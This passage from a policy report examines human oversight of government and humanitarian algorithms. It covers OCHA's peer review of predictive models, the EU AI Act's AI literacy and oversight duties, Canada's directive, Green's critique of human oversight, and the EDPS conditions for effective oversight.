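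A register is also unlikely to include tools that staff use without permission. Several people interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said that council staff secretly used ChatGPT, and that some had entered sensitive case notes. A manager would have to ask staff about this, preferably without threatening punishment.

Few members of the public are likely to read the records. Open Government Partnership reports that people the government consulted about the standard liked the idea of published information but thought specialists should scrutinise it for them. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 the government analysed how well the records increase public understanding and trust. For oversight, it would be more useful to know whether anyone has found a fault by reading a record.

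### OCHA's peer review of predictive models

OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data designed a process for reviewing the predictive models that aid agencies use, and described it in *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019). The Centre gave three reasons for the process: the sector had no common way to judge whether a model was technically sound, technical specialists might overlook the harm done by wrong predictions, and agencies could not always act on what a model predicted.

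The process in the 2019 draft has three steps and takes one to two months.

1. **Readiness.** An organisation that is building a model, or plans to use one, asks for a review. Within seven days, the Centre calls to find out what the model predicts, what action will follow and whether reviewers can see the code and data. If the model isn't ready, the Centre explains what is missing.
2. **Review.** A moderator from the Centre recruits three unpaid experts, in ethics, humanitarian work and data science, none of whom may belong to the organisation that submitted the model.
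3. **Results.** The moderator brings the reviewers together and writes a report on how reliable the model is and how to interpret it. The organisation receives the report privately and decides whether to publish any of it.

The ethics reviewer and the organisation fill in a grid together. Its rows are the people with a stake in the model, such as affected families, donors and the host government. Its columns are possible problems, including false positives, false negatives, bias and *gaming* (people changing their behaviour to influence the result). The reviewer marks each combination as good, worrisome or bad. For a flood model, a false negative might be "bad" for families and a false positive "bad" for the donor, so both can see before the flood that they want different thresholds.

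The technical reviewer examines the data sources, missing values, possible bias and test methods, and reruns the code where possible. The humanitarian reviewer asks whether anyone has checked the predictions on the ground, how long it takes to act on them, and whether there is money and local capacity to do so. The humanitarian questions can matter more than the technical ones. In Malawi, for example, evidence linking dry spells to need was lacking.

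A team with all three kinds of expertise can find faults that none of its members would find alone. But the review is voluntary, and an organisation can keep a bad result to itself. The Centre also builds models and helps others to use them, so it may be reluctant to criticise work it supports. A donor could deal with the secrecy by refusing to fund a model until it has read the full report. The donor would have to do this while agencies are designing the trigger, since nobody can wait two months once a flood is forecast.

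The Centre for Humanitarian Data updated the framework in May 2021. It is unclear whether the Centre still reviews models this way, so an agency should ask before relying on such a review. Either way, an agency can give the checklists to its own reviewers.

### What the law requires

#### AI literacy

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act applies to all organisations that provide or deploy AI systems, whatever their size. The original text required them to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI on their behalf. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have instead had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The new text, quoted by the Bundesnetzagentur, adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

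Organisations had to meet the old duty only "to their best extent", so it was less strict than Lewis Silkin (2026) suggests in calling the change a relaxation of a strict obligation. Still, an official could argue under the old text that a colleague's literacy was insufficient, and the new text makes it easier for the employer to reply that it ran a course.

AI literacy measures must reflect what staff already know, how the organisation uses the system and whom it affects. A general video about chatbots would therefore be poor training for caseworkers who can stop people's rent support. The Bundesnetzagentur says organisations do not need certificates or an AI officer, but recommends recording training and evaluating it regularly. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed.

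#### Overseers of high-risk systems

The AI Act has stricter rules for *high-risk* systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The housing model would probably count as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

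Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also suspend the system and inform the provider and the regulator.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amendments that changed Article 4 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the housing model. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

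Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and the working environment. A provider could add an on-screen warning while the deployer keeps sending each caseworker 120 files a day. They argue that deployers should share the duty to address automation bias and that a warning is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. This is their interpretation, and a court could take a narrower view.

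They also explain why the duty will be hard to enforce. One wrong decision cannot show that a caseworker deferred to the software, since she might have made the same mistake without it. An expert would have to look for signs across many decisions, such as time stamps showing that she approved each file within seconds.

People sometimes also disagree about which decisions were wrong. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider of hiring software considers its results fair if the software selects women at 80% or more of the rate for men. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, so it fails the provider's test. But the overseer has to apply discrimination law, not the provider's test, and may conclude that the selection was fair. With groups this small, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

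#### Canada's Directive

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets requirements for federal agencies according to a system's impact. In the 2021 version, quoted in Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), decisions with a high or very high impact needed "specific human intervention points", and "the final decision must be made by a human".

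Linking the requirements to impact is sensible because it focuses reviewers' time on the decisions that can do the most harm. But requiring a human to make the final decision does not ensure that they will notice a mistake.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green's article centres on this problem. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that staff can use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

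#### People cannot do what the policies ask

Green concludes from the research that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, thought facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges often overrule risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favoured release. Green doubts that explanations or training can solve the problem.

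He also sees the task as contradictory, because governments adopt algorithms expecting them to predict better than people do, then ask the same people to check the predictions.

#### The policies make bad systems look safe

The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that officials may approve a system they would otherwise reject because they believe a person will catch its mistakes. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, provided that the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that cannot change any decision, and that if the score can change one, the court should have examined whether it was good enough.

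The person overseeing an automated system can also be blamed for its errors. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the vendors, who had chosen to use the system, more responsible than the officers.

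#### Approval before use

Green proposes *institutional oversight* in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The agency would then have to publish this justification, and could use the algorithm only after it had passed a democratic review.

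The housing office could run the test with planted errors before launch and include the results. If caseworkers caught only 8 of 20 wrong recommendations, the office could not honestly present their review as a reliable safeguard. It would have to improve the model, limit what a flag can lead to or drop the plan.

#### How far the critique goes

The evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is strong but not uniform. Green himself cites a study of the Allegheny child-welfare tool in which staff overrode many of its errors. In the Dutch experiments described earlier, most people set aside a score when they had a written reason to doubt it. Green's argument about the contradictory task is weaker when the overseer has information that the model lacks. A caseworker can see from a payslip that a claimant was paid correctly without being better than the model at predicting overpayments.

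Institutional review also has weaknesses. The people who approve a system need data literacy too, and they depend on what the agency tells them, as Cabinet did with Robodebt. A review before launch cannot detect later changes, such as a new benefit rule or a rise in a river bed. Even a well-designed system will sometimes use a mistyped date, which someone has to correct in the individual file.

Later proposals therefore tend to combine the two. The EDPS accepts that human oversight can legitimise defective systems. It recommends public evaluation and approval before use, but treats human review as one safeguard among several. It also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, who would build *institutionalised distrust* into oversight. Organisations would have to justify using a system, much as Green suggests. Auditors would also serve limited terms, groups would share oversight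 decisions, and each overseer would have a narrow mandate. People could go to court, and organisations would publish how well their human oversight performs in tests. Laux acknowledges that none of this would guarantee safe systems.

### The EDPS's conditions for effective oversight

The EDPS takes four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues and considers them all necessary. A manager could check each one in the housing office.

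| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Overseers have the means to intervene | Can the caseworker keep a payment going before the software stops it? |
| They have the relevant information | Can she see the payslips and the facts behind the score, as well as the score itself? |
| They have agency | Has anyone overridden the software recently, and did it count against them? |
| They have fitting intentions | Does the office reward correct decisions, or only the overpayments staff find? |

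Data literacy mainly helps with the second condition. The others depend largely on how the organisation designs the software, manages its staff and sets its targets, and the EDPS says that individual overseers should not bear sole responsibility for meeting them. The EDPS explains the third condition, agency, as being able to override the system. Faas and colleagues, citing the same research, describe it as self-control, which someone may lack when exhausted. A caseworker on her 110th file of the day could have full authority to override the system and still lack the self-control they describe.

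The EDPS also recommends regular outside audits of the people as well as the software. It mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses domestic violence risk. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Like an override rate, that figure means little until an auditor checks whether the recommendations were right.

The EDPS cites airport security as an example of how to keep overseers alert. Software occasionally adds a fictional weapon to an X-ray image and immediately shows the screener whether they spotted it. A benefits office could do the same with fictional case files, but only if its software removed each one before it could affect a real payment.

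For some systems, the EDPS considers none of these measures sufficient. It says organisations should reject emotion recognition in recruitment instead of appointing someone to supervise it.
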